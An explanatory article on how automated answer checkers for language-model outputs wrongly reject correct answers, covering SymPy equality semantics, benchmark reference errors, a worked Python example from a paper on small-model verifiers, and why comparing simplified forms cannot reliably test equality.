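# When a verifier program rejects a correct answer: faulty equality tests in automated checking

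## What a verifier program does and how it can be wrong

A verifier program, or checker, is code that takes a proposed answer to a question and returns a verdict of True or False on whether the answer is correct. Usually it compares the proposed answer with a stored reference answer, but sometimes it recomputes the result. The proposed answers mostly come from language models, AI systems that produce text, and there are too many to mark by hand.

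A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for measuring models, and a model's score is the share of its answers that the checker accepts. A developer can also sample many answers to one question and keep one that the checker accepts. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each answer it produces, and the checker's verdict can be that reward, with 1 for True and 0 for False. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that this kind of training assumes a correct checker and that real checkers have their own failure modes.

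### One answer, four steps

Suppose a question asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads. The reference answer is 1/2, and a model's response ends "so the probability is 0.5." A person would easily see that this is correct. A verifier program has to extract the answer, parse it, compare it with the reference and return a verdict, and it can make an error at any of these steps.

Extraction means finding the answer in the surrounding text. Math-Verify, a widely used open-source checker, tries a list of search patterns in order, from the most concrete answer format to the most general, according to a copy of its documentation at Ecosyste.ms. If several pieces of text match, it starts with the last and keeps the first match it can convert into a mathematical expression. A checker in the reinforcement-learning code of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, uses a narrower rule. It takes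 the text between a pair of answer tags in the response, and takes the reference answer from the box around the final result in the stored solution. This rule finds nothing in a response that omits the tags. For the coin question, extraction should yield "0.5", but a badly written pattern may include the full stop.

Parsing turns the extracted text into a mathematical object. Many checkers use a computer algebra system for this, which is software that manipulates mathematical expressions exactly. Most of these checkers use SymPy, a Python library. The paper *SymPy* (2017) gives the example (x² − 2x + 3)/y, which the library stores in symbolic form without calculating a number.

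SymPy stores every expression as a tree. In the tutorial *Advanced Expression Manipulation*, the tree for x² + xy has an addition at the top, which branches into a power, with x and 2 below it, and a product, with x and y below it. A plain number is a single node, but that node can be one of several types. The text "1/2" becomes an exact fraction, stored as an integer numerator and denominator, as Pedregosa explains in *Sympy*. The text "0.5" becomes a floating-point number, the limited-precision format computers use for decimals. So the parser turns the reference and the proposed answer into different types of object, although they have the same value.

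The result depends on the kind of comparison. A checker that compares characters returns False for "1/2" and "0.5", while one that converts both to decimals returns True. Brown University's *SymPy's Architecture* explains that SymPy's equality operator, written ==, tests structural equality, which means that two expressions have the same tree. The expressions x² + xy and x(x + y) have value equality, which means that they have the same value for every x and y. But == returns False because the first tree has an addition at the top and the second has a multiplication.

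SymPy used to make an exception for plain numbers, so the exact fraction 1/2 compared as equal to the floating-point 0.5. From version 1.13 on, the same comparison gives False. The SymPy developer Aaron Meurer pointed out the change in June 2024, in the discussion thread *SymPy 1.13.0rc1 released*, and SymPy's *Release Notes for 1.13* mark it as a breaking change, meaning one that can alter the behaviour of existing programs. Benjamin (2024) announced the final version on 8 July in *SymPy 1.13.0 released*. A checker that relied on == for the coin question would have accepted the answer before the upgrade and rejected it afterwards, although its own code had not changed.

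Some checkers try several comparisons in turn. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested one that first compares the characters, then the numerical values to within one part in ten thousand, and only then uses SymPy. In that program, 0.5 fails the character comparison but passes the numerical one.

A verifier program may fail before it returns a verdict, either because its parser cannot read the text or because a calculation runs out of time. Xin counts these cases separately from rejections because a checker that has crashed has not judged the answer. But a training run still requires a score for every response, and if it records a crash as 0, a correct answer gets the same score as if the checker had rejected it.

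### Counting the two kinds of mistake

A false rejection occurs when the checker returns False on a correct answer, and a false acceptance when it returns True on a wrong one. Most papers call these a false negative and a false positive. The table shows 100 invented answers, of which 60 are correct.

| | Checker returns True | Checker returns False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 51 | 9 (false rejections) | 60 |
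| Wrong answers | 2 (false acceptances) | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

The acceptance rate on correct answers is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, here 51/60, or 85%. Papers also call it recall or the true positive rate. Its complement, 9/60 or 15%, is the false negative rate. Gupta and Joshi write both error rates as conditional probabilities. Let r\* be the reward that the designer intends (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) and r̃ the reward that the checker actually gives. Then

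- false negative rate: ρ⁻ = P(r̃ = 0 | r\* = 1) = 9/60 = 15%
- false positive rate: ρ⁺ = P(r̃ = 1 | r\* = 0) = 2/40 = 5%

A benchmark with this checker would report a score of 53% for a model that in fact answered 60% of the questions correctly.

The rate of false rejection depends on the denominator. The nine false rejections are 15% of the correct answers, 9% of all answers and 19% of the rejected answers, and someone could quote any of the three as the rate. The share among rejected answers also rises as the model improves, even when the checker stays the same, so a rejection is weaker evidence of a mistake when the model is better. Suppose the checker still rejects 15% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, but the model answers 80 of the 100 questions correctly instead of 60. The checker then rejects 12 correct answers and 19 wrong ones, so 39% of its rejections are false.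 With 98 correct answers, the figure is about 89%.

Xin found that four common checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers constructed to equal the reference.

### Fixed programs and programs written for one question

Math-Verify and the PyTorch code are rule-based checkers, which apply the same fixed rules to every question. They tend to make systematic errors, which recur whenever an answer has a certain property, such as a particular format. A longer benchmark would measure the resulting distortion more precisely but would not remove it. For example, if two models are right equally often but one writes decimals and the other fractions, a checker that compares characters against references written as fractions will repeatedly reject the first model's correct answers and accept all of the second's.

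A language model can also write a new checker for each question, tailored to do what a general checker cannot. If the question asks for a root of an equation, for instance, the checker can substitute the proposed root into the equation, without needing a stored root. But because the checker has never been used before, nobody has had a chance to find its bugs. Gupta and Joshi discuss tests that language models wrote for software repairs. Many of these tests rejected the repair listed as correct in the benchmark.

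Both kinds of program differ from a model judge, which is a language model that reads the two answers and decides whether they match. A judge handles unusual notation better but makes errors of its own. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that wrongly accepted a response consisting of a single colon.

### Three causes of a wrongful rejection

A verifier program can return False for a correct answer because the reference answer is wrong, because the program is faulty, or because it checks for something the question didn't require. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks, and they report cases of all three.

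In one of them, only the checker was at fault. Three identical balls lie on a smooth surface with a rope around them, a fourth rests on top, and the problem is to find the tension in the rope if each ball has weight P. The model's answer was P/(3√6), and the reference was √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the reference. The question was well posed and both answers were right, but the benchmark's scoring program gave the model zero.

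*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, a typical one taking a world expert about a day or less. Physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, so a program that compares formulas might reject a correct answer. To avoid this, the team replaced formulas with numerical answers. They had considered using a model to rewrite each answer in standard notation and pass it to a symbolic program, but decided against it because the model would add another source of error. One problem, for example, originally asked for the rate at which axions (hypothetical particles) convert to photons in a material. The final version supplies values for the coupling strength, the refractive index, the axion's velocity and other quantities, and asks for the rate at two axion masses, in a fixed unit and order.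 The prompts also include values for quantities that don't affect the result.

This made the comparison easy, but the answer key could still be wrong. The team at first judged that GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model, had made mistakes on several problems. On closer inspection, and after consulting the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' original solutions. The experts corrected these, and in every such case the model's answer was right. With web access, its final score was 49 out of 50. As in the arithmetic above, when a model is right this often, a rejection should prompt people to recheck the key. Even the one remaining failure is debatable. The task was to find a differential equation whose solution matches a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues concede that their own solution somewhat exploits the wording of the prompt.

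A reference answer can also be wrong in a cruder way. Ansari and colleagues describe a question about the apparent angles between four stars, for which the stored answer was −√2. The question asks for a ratio of two terms of the form 1 − cos θ. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither term can be negative, and the ratio can't be either. The correct value is 2 − √2. According to the reviewer, the stored solution had the right algebraic expression but an error in the final arithmetic. A perfect equality test would have accepted the answer about the rope, but it would still have rejected the correct answer to this question.

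The remaining cause is a requirement missing from the question. In another case from the audit, the solver must find the lowest energy of a system of interacting quantum spins to three decimal places, but the question doesn't include the formula for the energy. Some physicists express spin with the Pauli matrices and others with operators half as large. Each term in the energy multiplies two of these, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. If a solver picks the convention that the question's author did not intend, the verifier rejects the answer, even though nothing in the question shows that the choice was wrong. Chandra and colleagues found two prompts with unspecified conventions after their final runs. They widened the grading key to allow for the choices that had come up and warned that other ambiguities might remain.

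Whether a rejection is false also depends on the form of answer the question requires. Rejecting 2/4 is correct if the question asks for a fraction in lowest terms, but false if it doesn't. It matters, too, which forms the checker claims to handle. Xin records these in a "contract" for each checker, and does not count it as a defect if a program rejects a boxed answer when its contract doesn't cover them. Xin acknowledges that deciding which forms go into a contract is a judgement call, and includes the contracts in the published code so that others can dispute them.

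The causes are not always easy to tell apart. Ansari and colleagues used one label, benchmark error, for wrong references and incomplete questions, and another for grader faults. Two reviewers labeled each of 196 rejected answers and disagreed on 56. In 34 of those disagreements, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other the grader. A question about the force between the ends of a polymer chain shows how this can happen. The model gave the force a minus sign to show that it pulls the ends together, while the reference gave only its size. The audit classified this as a grader error, but it would have been just as reasonable to say that the question should have specified the sign convention.

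## A correct answer rejected, line by line

*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) includes a Python program that rejects a correct solution to a short algebra problem. The paper also shows the problem, the solution and the program's output, so readers can follow the error from start to finish.

The paper is about whether very small language models, with between 360 million and about a billion parameters, can check solutions to mathematical problems. Models of this size often get arithmetic wrong, even when they only have to review a finished solution. In another of the paper's examples, a solution doubles 37 and gets 374, and the model that reviews it approves every step. Kang and colleagues therefore put a filter before the review. A small model reads the question and the solution and writes a Python program, which should print True if the solution is correct and False if it isn't. A False removes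 the solution, and the reviewing model's scores count only for the solutions that remain. (The full system generates four programs per solution and keeps the solution if any of them prints True.)

The program has no stored reference answer, so it has to work out the answer from the question and compare its result with the answer in the solution. The small models learned to write such programs from examples by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model released in July 2024. The prompt for GPT-4o mini contained several rules about numbers. To compare floating-point numbers, the program should use math.isclose instead of ==. This Python function returns True if two numbers are close enough. The program should also write fractions with SymPy's exact Rational type, and simplify fractions and square roots without converting them to decimals.

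### The problem and the program

The problem comes from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It defines an operation on positive integers,

a & b = √(ab + a) / √(ab − b),

and asks for 9 & 2 as a common fraction in simplest radical form. With a = 9 and b = 2, the quantity under the upper root is 18 + 9 = 27 and the one under the lower root is 18 − 2 = 16. The result is √27/√16, or 3√3/4. The solution goes through the same steps and gives the same answer, and the reviewing model agrees with it.

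The program defines a function for the operation, but rewrites the formula with both quantities under a single root, √((ab + a)/(ab − b)), which is valid because both are positive. It then sets a to 9 and b to 2, calls the function, and enters the solution's answer as an exact expression. Finally, it applies SymPy's simplify function to the function's result and the solution's answer, and compares them with ==. The table shows the value and type at each stage. Kang and colleagues print only the final False, and the earlier values follow from the rules of Python and SymPy.

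| Step | Value | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ab + a | 27 | Python integer |
| ab − b | 16 | Python integer |
| First divided by second | 1.6875 | Python floating-point number |
| SymPy's square root of that | 1.29903810567666 | SymPy floating-point number |
| The solution's answer | 3√3/4 | exact SymPy expression |
| Comparison with == | False | |

The fault is in the third row. Python evaluates the division before passing the result to SymPy, and dividing one Python integer by another gives a floating-point number. SymPy's *Gotchas and Pitfalls*, a page of the library's documentation, warns about this with an example in which a user types x to the power 1/2 and gets x to the power 0.5 instead of √x. In the program for 9 & 2, SymPy receives 1.6875 instead of 27/16, so the square root it computes is also a decimal. The two calls to simplify make no difference because neither that decimal nor 3√3/4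 can be simplified further.

The division introduces no rounding error. Computers store floating-point numbers in binary, and 16 is a power of two, so 27/16 is stored exactly as 1.6875. The rounding happens at the root, which is irrational and so has no exact decimal or binary form. SymPy rounds the root because 1.6875 is a floating-point number.

If the program had kept the question's two separate roots, SymPy would have received the integers 27 and 16, simplified √27 to 3√3 and √16 to 4, and produced the same expression as the solution. The verdict therefore depended on a mathematically valid rearrangement.

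The program for the solution that doubled 37 ends with the same kind of comparison, and it works. In that problem, half of 3x − 9 is x + 37, and the task is to find x. This program also divides by an ordinary integer, 2, but because the expression being divided contains the symbol x, SymPy handles the division and converts the 2 to an exact number. Only dividing one ordinary number by another is dangerous. SymPy then solves the equation exactly and gets 83, and comparing this with the solution's 383 correctly returns False.

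The program for 9 & 2 followed the rule about fractions when it entered the solution's answer, 3/4, as a Rational. It broke that rule in the function, so it also compared a floating-point number with ==. The mistake is easy to overlook because the code contains no decimal points.

### The paper's explanation and its remedy

Kang and colleagues explain the rejection differently, writing that the comparison can fail because "symbolic expressions can differ in form even when they are mathematically equivalent". They recommend sp.Eq, SymPy's function for stating an equation, as a more reliable test.

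Verifiers do reject correct answers written in a different form, for instance x(x + y) instead of x² + xy, and people run into related problems with ==. Horváth (2025), in *stats.P doesn't work well with ==*, used SymPy to calculate the probability that a die shows 3 and got 0. Before SymPy calculated any probability, == compared the object representing the die with the number 3 and returned False because they were different objects.

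But it isn't what went wrong with 9 & 2, because the two sides of that comparison are not mathematically equivalent. Every floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so it is rational, while 3√3/4 is irrational. The two values differ by less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but even a perfect test of value equality would have returned False. The solution is right and the question is clear, but by the last line the program is comparing the solution's answer with a number that is only approximately correct.

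This also undermines the remedy of replacing == with Eq. According to SymPy's glossary, == always returns True or False, while an equation made with Eq may remain unevaluated. Eq can also recognise equalities that == misses. A post in the Python forum thread *Include `math.sign`* shows it confirming that log(sin²4 + cos²4) equals 0. Eq could well be an improvement for a program whose two sides are exact but written differently, but for 9 & 2 it would have to return true for two unequal numbers.

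The next table compares Eq with three other possible changes to the program. The results are based on the documented behaviour of Python and SymPy, not on running the altered code.

| Change to the program | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make a and b SymPy integers | True | 27/16 stays an exact fraction, and its root is 3√3/4 |
| Test whether simplify(result − answer) == 0 | False | The difference is tiny but not zero |
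| Use sp.Eq(result, answer) | False, or an unevaluated equation | The two values are not equal |
| Use math.isclose(result, answer) | True | The values agree to about 16 digits |

The first change removes the cause. Converting a alone would be enough, because the product ab appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so SymPy would then do all the arithmetic. SymPy's *Best Practices* recommends avoiding floating-point numbers for any quantity whose exact value is known.

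The second change is a method that SymPy's documentation suggests for testing symbolic equality, and it reduces (x + 1)² − (x² + 2x + 1) to 0. It is less useful when the calculation includes a decimal. *Best Practices* gives the example of the sine of π, which SymPy evaluates as 0 if π is exact but as about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ if π comes from Python's math module. *Gotchas and Pitfalls* shows a much larger error. It multiplies cos²x + sin²x − 1, which equals 0 for every x, by a 20-digit number and substitutes the decimal 0.1 for x. The result should still be 0, but its absolute value is more than 1,000.

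With Eq, the program will probably print False. If SymPy fails to establish that the numbers differ, it leaves the equation unevaluated, and the program prints the equation. Either way, the program doesn't print True, which the solution needs to pass.

The last change follows the prompt's rule. The function math.isclose converts both sides to floating-point numbers and, by default, allows a relative difference of one part in a billion, far more than the rounding error here. Programmers often need such a tolerance even for simple sums. In the standard example, which Astral's *float-equality-comparison (RUF069)* also uses, 0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3 is false in Python. But a tolerance can also let through a wrong answer that is close to the correct one. The prompt permits both math and SymPy, whereas SymPy's *Best Practices* advises against importing math alongside SymPy at all, because math's constants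 and functions produce inexact numbers.

None of the four changes would make the program check whether the answer is in simplest radical form, which the question requires. If a solution had stopped at √27/4, SymPy would have simplified it to 3√3/4 as soon as the program entered it.

Other computer algebra systems test equality differently. According to Wolfram Research's *Equal* (1988), the Wolfram Language's equality test ignores the last digits of ordinary floating-point numbers, so 2.6 − 2.5 == 0.1 succeeds. As a result, x can equal y and y can equal z without x being equal to z. On a Maxima mailing list, Stavros M. (2025) reports that Maxima's equality test treats the floating-point version of π as equal to π itself, but not a version stored with more digits. A program with the same design might therefore have accepted 3√3/4 in either system.

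### Before and after SymPy 1.13

The change to == in SymPy 1.13 can't explain this rejection. The old exception covered only plain numbers, and 3√3/4 is a product of a fraction and a root, so the comparison should return False in both older and newer versions.

With other inputs, the result would depend on the version. For example, 2 & 1 is √4/√1 = 2. The program would divide 4 by 1 to get 4.0, take the root to get 2.0, and compare this with the exact integer 2. As with the coin question, that comparison returned True before version 1.13 and has returned False since. An author who tested the program on whole-number answers under the old version could have concluded that it worked.

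Meurer (2024) defends the change because exact and floating-point numbers have different properties and shouldn't count as interchangeable. The old rule was also inconsistent, since 2 equalled 2.0 but x² did not equal x to the power 2.0. Python finds objects in sets and dictionaries by a number called a hash, which is supposed to be the same for equal objects. Under the old rule, an exact number and a decimal could be equal and have different hashes. According to the forum post about Eq, sets and dictionaries rely on ==, so SymPy's developers had to choose between an operator that makes these lookups efficient and one that tests mathematical equality.

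These are good reasons for a mathematics library, but they make == the wrong operator for a checker that may compare values of different types. The same release also made == return False for two floating-point numbers stored with different precision, even if both are 2.0. A checker that uses Eq instead still depends partly on the SymPy version, since the release notes for 1.13 also list a fix to Eq, which had wrongly returned False in some cases involving floating-point numbers.

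### How many correct solutions the filter removed

Kang and colleagues measured the effect of the filter on MATH500 with Llama-3.2-1B, a model from Meta with about a billion parameters. With the review alone, precision, the share of accepted solutions that were correct, was 0.6153. Adding the filter raised precision to 0.7666 but lowered recall, the share of correct answers accepted, from 0.7759 to 0.7427. The overall share of right verdicts rose from 80.91% to 86.99%.

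| Per 1,000 solutions | Review alone | Filter and review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 209 | 200 |
| Correct, rejected | 60 | 69 |
| Wrong, accepted | 131 | 61 |
| Wrong, rejected | 600 | 670 |

The filter removed more than half of the wrong solutions that the review would have accepted (70) and about 4% of the correct ones (9). On these numbers, it was clearly worth having. Kang and colleagues attribute the loss of correct solutions mainly to faulty Python code, but they don't break the faults down by type, so we can't tell how many of the nine were lost because a program mixed decimals with exact numbers.

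Nine in 1,000 also understates how often a single program goes wrong. The filter removes a solution only if all four programs fail to print True, so a faulty program like the one for 9 & 2 does no harm if another of the four gets the comparison right. The filter may also have rejected some of the 60 correct solutions that the review rejected, and the totals wouldn't show it.

These were very small models from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to the programs that today's leading models write. But the fault doesn't depend on the model, since Python would divide 27 by 16 the same way if a person had written the code.

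Another set of figures in the paper, which is harder to interpret, compares the programs' verdicts with those of programs written by the teacher, GPT-4o mini, and treats the teacher's verdicts as correct. The one-billion-parameter model agreed with the teacher in 76.87% of cases, with a precision of 0.8720 and a recall of 0.6946. If rejection counts as the positive result, as the caption states, the teacher also rejected 87% of the solutions that the small model's programs rejected, but those programs caught only 69% of the solutions the teacher rejected. Their main weakness would then be letting wrong solutions through.

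In the text of the paper, Kang and colleagues have it the other way round. They take the high precision to mean that the programs filter out more than 85% of the solutions the teacher considered incorrect, and the low recall to mean that the programs sometimes remove correct ones. If rejection is the positive result, the first claim is about recall and the second is about precision.

The arithmetic gives some support to the caption, which treats rejection as the positive result. On that reading, the teacher rejected about 57% of the solutions. If acceptance is the positive result, the teacher accepted about 57%, which would be surprisingly high given that only about 27% of Llama-3.2-1B's solutions to these problems were correct. This doesn't settle the matter, because Kang and colleagues don't specify which solutions they used for the comparison. The rate of disputed rejections depends heavily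 on the reading. The small model's programs rejected about 13% of the solutions that the teacher accepted if the caption is right, and about 31% if acceptance is the positive result.

Neither percentage directly measures how often correct answers were rejected, because the teacher's programs can contain the same faults. If both programs divided 27 by 16 in Python and rejected 3√3/4, the comparison would count this as a success. Larger models were not much better at reproducing the teacher's verdicts. Agreement was 77% with one billion parameters, 80% with three billion and 79% with eight billion.

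## Why comparing simplified forms does not test equality

Even when every number is exact, a checker that simplifies the reference answer and the proposed answer and then compares the results can return False for equal answers. Kang and colleagues suspected this fault in the program for 9 & 2.

### Three meanings of "equal"

Two expressions are structurally equal if they have the same tree, and equal in value if they have the same value wherever the question's conditions hold. A third kind of equality requires an answer to have both the right value and the form the question asked for, such as a factorised expression or a fraction in lowest terms.

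An example in STACK's *Equivalence answer tests* involves all three. STACK is a system that marks students' algebra with the help of Maxima. Suppose a teacher asks students to expand (x + 1)², and one of them answers x² + x + x + 1. The value is right and there are no brackets left, but the student hasn't added x and x together. Another student's 2x + x² + 1 has no such loose ends, only an unusual order. Whether either answer deserves the mark depends on what the teacher wanted to test, so STACK lets the teacher choose how strict to be:

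- CasEqual requires identical trees.
- EqualComAss ignores the order and grouping of terms, so x + y matches y + x, but x + x doesn't match 2x.
- AlgEquiv, the most commonly used, compares values.
- SubstEquiv also ignores the choice of letters, so A + B matches a + b. It tries every possible renaming, and for that reason it works with at most four variables.

The next table applies the three meanings to some simple pairs.

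| Pair | Same tree? | Same value? | Right form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 | No | Yes, for every x | Depends on whether the question says "factorise" or "expand" |
| √(x²) and x | No | For real x, only if x ≥ 0 | Not usually at issue |
| 2/4 and 1/2, where the question asks for lowest terms | Not as typed, but yes in SymPy | Yes | 2/4 is wrong |

In the last row, even the strict == operator returns True because SymPy reduces 2/4 to 1/2 as soon as it creates the fraction, before any comparison. It also turns x + x into 2x automatically. A checker that enforces lowest terms must therefore look at the text of the answer or tell the parser not to evaluate it. STACK's CasEqual always runs with simplification switched off.

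A test that checks only whether two expressions have the same value can accept answers a teacher would reject. Isaac Physics, a website that sets and marks physics questions, uses SymPy to compare answers, and its *Marking Maths, Part 2* describes SymPy as "far too good at what it does". In its example, the correct answer is F/m, but a student could enter a long expression with many square roots and an unnecessary G that still simplifies to F/m. The problem is more serious when a question asks students to factorise an expression, because the original expression has the same value as the factorised answer. The developers therefore added a separate check on the form of the answer.

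So both systems are right to reject some answers that equal the reference, but in both, somebody chose the test with the question in mind. A benchmark checker usually has only a stored answer and the same test for every question. A structural test imposes requirements on form that most of the questions don't include, while a value test ignores the requirements that some of them do include, such as "simplest radical form" in the problem about 9 & 2.

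### What the variable is allowed to be

Whether two expressions are equal depends on the question's conditions, which often go unstated. By default, SymPy treats every symbol as a complex number, which may be negative. It therefore does not simplify √(x²) to x, because when x = −1 the root is 1. If the programmer declares x positive, SymPy simplifies √(x²) to x.

Cook (2026), in *Simplifying expressions in SymPy*, gives a less obvious example. The expressions √(x − 1)√(x + 1) and √(x² − 1) differ at x = −2, though most people would combine the first into the second. At that value, the product is √(−3)√(−1) = (i√3)(i) = −√3, while the combined root is √3. SymPy does not combine the roots unless the programmer states that x ≥ 0.

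This caution suits a mathematics library, but it can make a checker reject correct answers. A physics student may reasonably assume that a mass is positive, and a geometry problem about a triangle with side x doesn't need to say that x isn't complex. When the Isaac Physics developers tried the complicated version of F/m, SymPy evaluated it as unequal to F/m because it did not replace √(x²) with x. That result was correct for complex numbers, but the variables in the question were a force and a mass.

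SymPy's developers recommend declaring the assumptions, but this can cause another error, because SymPy treats two symbols with the same name and different assumptions as different symbols. If one z is declared positive and the other has no assumptions, z == z returns False, and their sum prints as z + z instead of 2z. When SymPy parses text, it creates symbols without assumptions unless the programmer passes the declared symbols to the parser. So a checker could build its reference answer from a positive z, parse a model's answer of z, and reject it. Subtracting one from the other wouldn't help, because z − z would not cancel.

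A checker can also accept a wrong answer. If x can be negative, √(x²) simplifies to |x|, but a checker that declares x positive will also accept x.

### What a comparison of simplified forms can establish

A canonical form for a class of expressions is a rewriting that preserves each expression's value and turns all expressions with the same value into the same expression. Lowest terms with a positive denominator is a canonical form for fractions, since 2/4, 3/6 and −5/−10 all become 1/2. With a canonical form, a checker can test whether two expressions have the same value by rewriting both and comparing the resulting trees.

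A zero test is a procedure that decides whether an expression equals zero. Danilov and Turuntaev (2016) point out in *Reliability of Checking an Answer Given by a Mathematical Expression* that a = b exactly when a − b = 0, so a zero test also decides whether two expressions are equal. A canonical form provides a zero test, since one can rewrite a − b in that form and check whether the result is 0. In principle, a zero test also provides a canonical form, since one could list every expression in the class in a fixed order and take the first one equal to a as a's canonical form. But this method is too slow to be practical, and a zero test is usually much easier to find than a canonical form.

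Many checkers, like the program for 9 & 2, test simplify(a) == simplify(b). The reasoning behind this test goes as follows.

1. The function simplify doesn't change values, so simplify(a) equals a and simplify(b) equals b.
2. If the two results are the same tree, they have the same value, and therefore a = b.
3. If the results are different trees, then a ≠ b.

Step 2 is correct, but step 3 would be correct only if simplify always turned equal expressions into the same tree, called a canonical form, and it doesn't. Leaving aside bugs in SymPy and assumptions that don't fit the question, a result of True is reliable, but a result of False shows only that simplify produced two different trees. All the errors are therefore false rejections. This makes the fault hard to notice, because an author who tries the checker on a few wrong answers will get False every time, as expected.

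The paper *SymPy* emphasises that simplification "is not a rigorously defined mathematical operation". According to SymPy's reference page, *简化* ("Simplification"), the simplify function tries many strategies and scores each result, by default by counting its operations. If the result has more than 1.7 times as many operations as the input, simplify returns the input unchanged. The page also warns that the strategies may change in future versions, so an upgrade could alter a checker's verdicts.

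The simplest form of an expression depends on how one measures complexity. The page's example, for positive a and b, is log(a) + log(b) + log(a)·log(1/b), which has eight operations. By default, simplify turns this into log(a·b^(1 − log a)), which has five. If the user makes each power count as ten operations, simplify returns log(a) + log(b) − log(a)·log(b) instead. All three expressions are equal, and none is the only correct simplification.

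Comparing simplified forms fails for the squared bracket from the table because simplify leaves both the bracket and its expansion unchanged. *化简* ("Simplifying"), xinetzone's notes on SymPy, shows that simplify returns x² + 2x + 1 as it is, while a different function, factor, turns it into (x + 1)². Simplify will not expand (x + 1)² either. The bracket contains two operations (an addition and a square) and the expanded form contains four (a square, a multiplication and two additions), so expanding would double the count, which is over the limit of 1.7.

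| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (x + 1)² == x² + 2x + 1 | False | The trees differ |
| simplify((x + 1)²) == simplify(x² + 2x + 1) | False | Neither side changes |
| simplify((x + 1)² − (x² + 2x + 1)) == 0 | True | The terms cancel |

The simplify function doesn't find (x + 1)², although that form is shorter and SymPy can produce it. According to the official tutorial, simplify is "entirely heuristical" and can miss simplifications that SymPy is capable of.

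Other computer algebra systems have the same weakness. In MathWorks' *Problems using the equality indicator in the Symbolic Toolbox*, a MATLAB user describes two long economic formulas of the form N/(A + N) and 1/(A/N + 1). Comparing their simplified forms gave 0 (false), as did comparing their factorised forms, but the ratio of the two formulas simplified to 1. A reply from March 2012 explains that the equality operator compares syntax, and that the formulas have the same value "where both are defined". This qualification matters if N can be 0, because the first formula is then 0 (provided A isn't) and the second divides by zero.

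The Wolfram Language's simplifier isn't canonical either. Wolfram Research's *Simplify* (1988) warns that results may depend on the names of the symbols. Its example is (1 − a²)/b² under the condition a² + b² = 1, followed by the same problem with c in place of a. Both expressions equal 1, so a canonical simplifier would return 1 for both.

### Why subtracting first works better

The test simplify(a − b) == 0 only requires simplify to reduce one expression to zero, rather than bring two expressions to the same form. The subtraction puts both answers into one expression, where their terms can cancel. Zero contains no operations, so if any of the strategies reaches it, no other result can score better under the scoring rule. In the example above, expanding (x + 1)² on its own does not reduce the number of operations, but expanding it in (x + 1)² − x² − 2x − 1 makes all the terms cancel.

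Even so, SymPy's developers warn in the official tutorial that this test is "not infallible". A result of 0 shows that the answers are equal, but they may also be equal when simplify returns something else. Isaac Physics's developers likewise note that a negative verdict from SymPy might mean that the expressions differ or only that SymPy couldn't simplify them far enough, so they also compared the values of the two expressions at random points.

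STACK's AlgEquiv is a difference test too, and its documentation is frank about where it fails. One case comes from Girolamo Cardano's algebra book *Ars Magna*:

∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10) = 2

AlgEquiv can't establish that ∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10) = 2, although the proof takes only a few lines by hand. Since √108 = 6√3, cubing √3 + 1 and √3 − 1 shows that they are the two cube roots, and their difference is 2.

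Some answers, such as sets, can't be subtracted. STACK rewrites the elements of a set and compares them as text, so this test has all the problems of comparing forms. It treats {−√2/√3} and {−2/√6} as different sets, though both contain only −√6/3. Maxima has a stronger function, radcan, that would show that they are equal. STACK doesn't apply it automatically because radcan would also multiply out an answer such as (x − a)⁶⁰⁰⁰ and bring the system to a halt. Equations need another convention, for repeated roots. STACK currently treats (x − 2)² = 0 and x = 2 as not equivalent because 2 is a double root of the first and a single root of the second, although this difference normally wouldn't matter in a question that asks for the solutions.

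### Richardson's theorem

Could a better simplifier make the difference test infallible? In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that it could not, at least for a broad class of functions. Weisstein, in *Richardson's Theorem*, defines the class as all expressions that one can build from

- the rational numbers, π and ln 2,
- the variable x,
- addition, multiplication and composition (putting one function inside another), and
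- the sine, exponential and absolute value functions.

Whether an expression E in this class equals 0 for every x is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can finish with the right answer for every E.

The proof shows that a zero test for this class could also decide whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no algorithm can do. Let P(t₁, …, tₖ) = 0 be such an equation. The proof constructs an expression E that is zero for every x exactly when the equation has no whole-number solution.

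The construction starts from the fact that sin(πt) is zero only when t is a whole number. The sum

P² + sin²(πt₁) + … + sin²(πtₖ)

can't be negative, and it is zero only if every t is a whole number and P = 0. So it reaches zero for some real values of the t's exactly when the equation has a whole-number solution.

This isn't quite enough, because the sum could come very close to zero without ever reaching it. Richardson therefore multiplied the terms by factors that grow quickly. The new sum, F, is still 0 at any solution, but if there is no solution, F stays above 1 everywhere. It is now enough to get near a solution, where F is less than 1, without hitting it exactly.

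That slack allows a single variable to replace all k variables. Functions such as x sin x and x sin x³ swing ever more widely as x grows. Richardson nested them to obtain k functions of x that can approximate any list of k numbers as closely as desired, all at the same x. Substituting these functions for the t's makes F a function of x alone, and F falls below 1 for some x exactly when the equation has a solution.

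The last ingredient is the absolute value. Let

E = |F − 1| − (F − 1).

The two parts cancel wherever F is at least 1, so E is zero there, and E is positive wherever F is below 1. So E is zero for every x exactly when the equation has no solution. A program that could always recognise whether an expression is zero everywhere could therefore decide whether each such equation has a solution.

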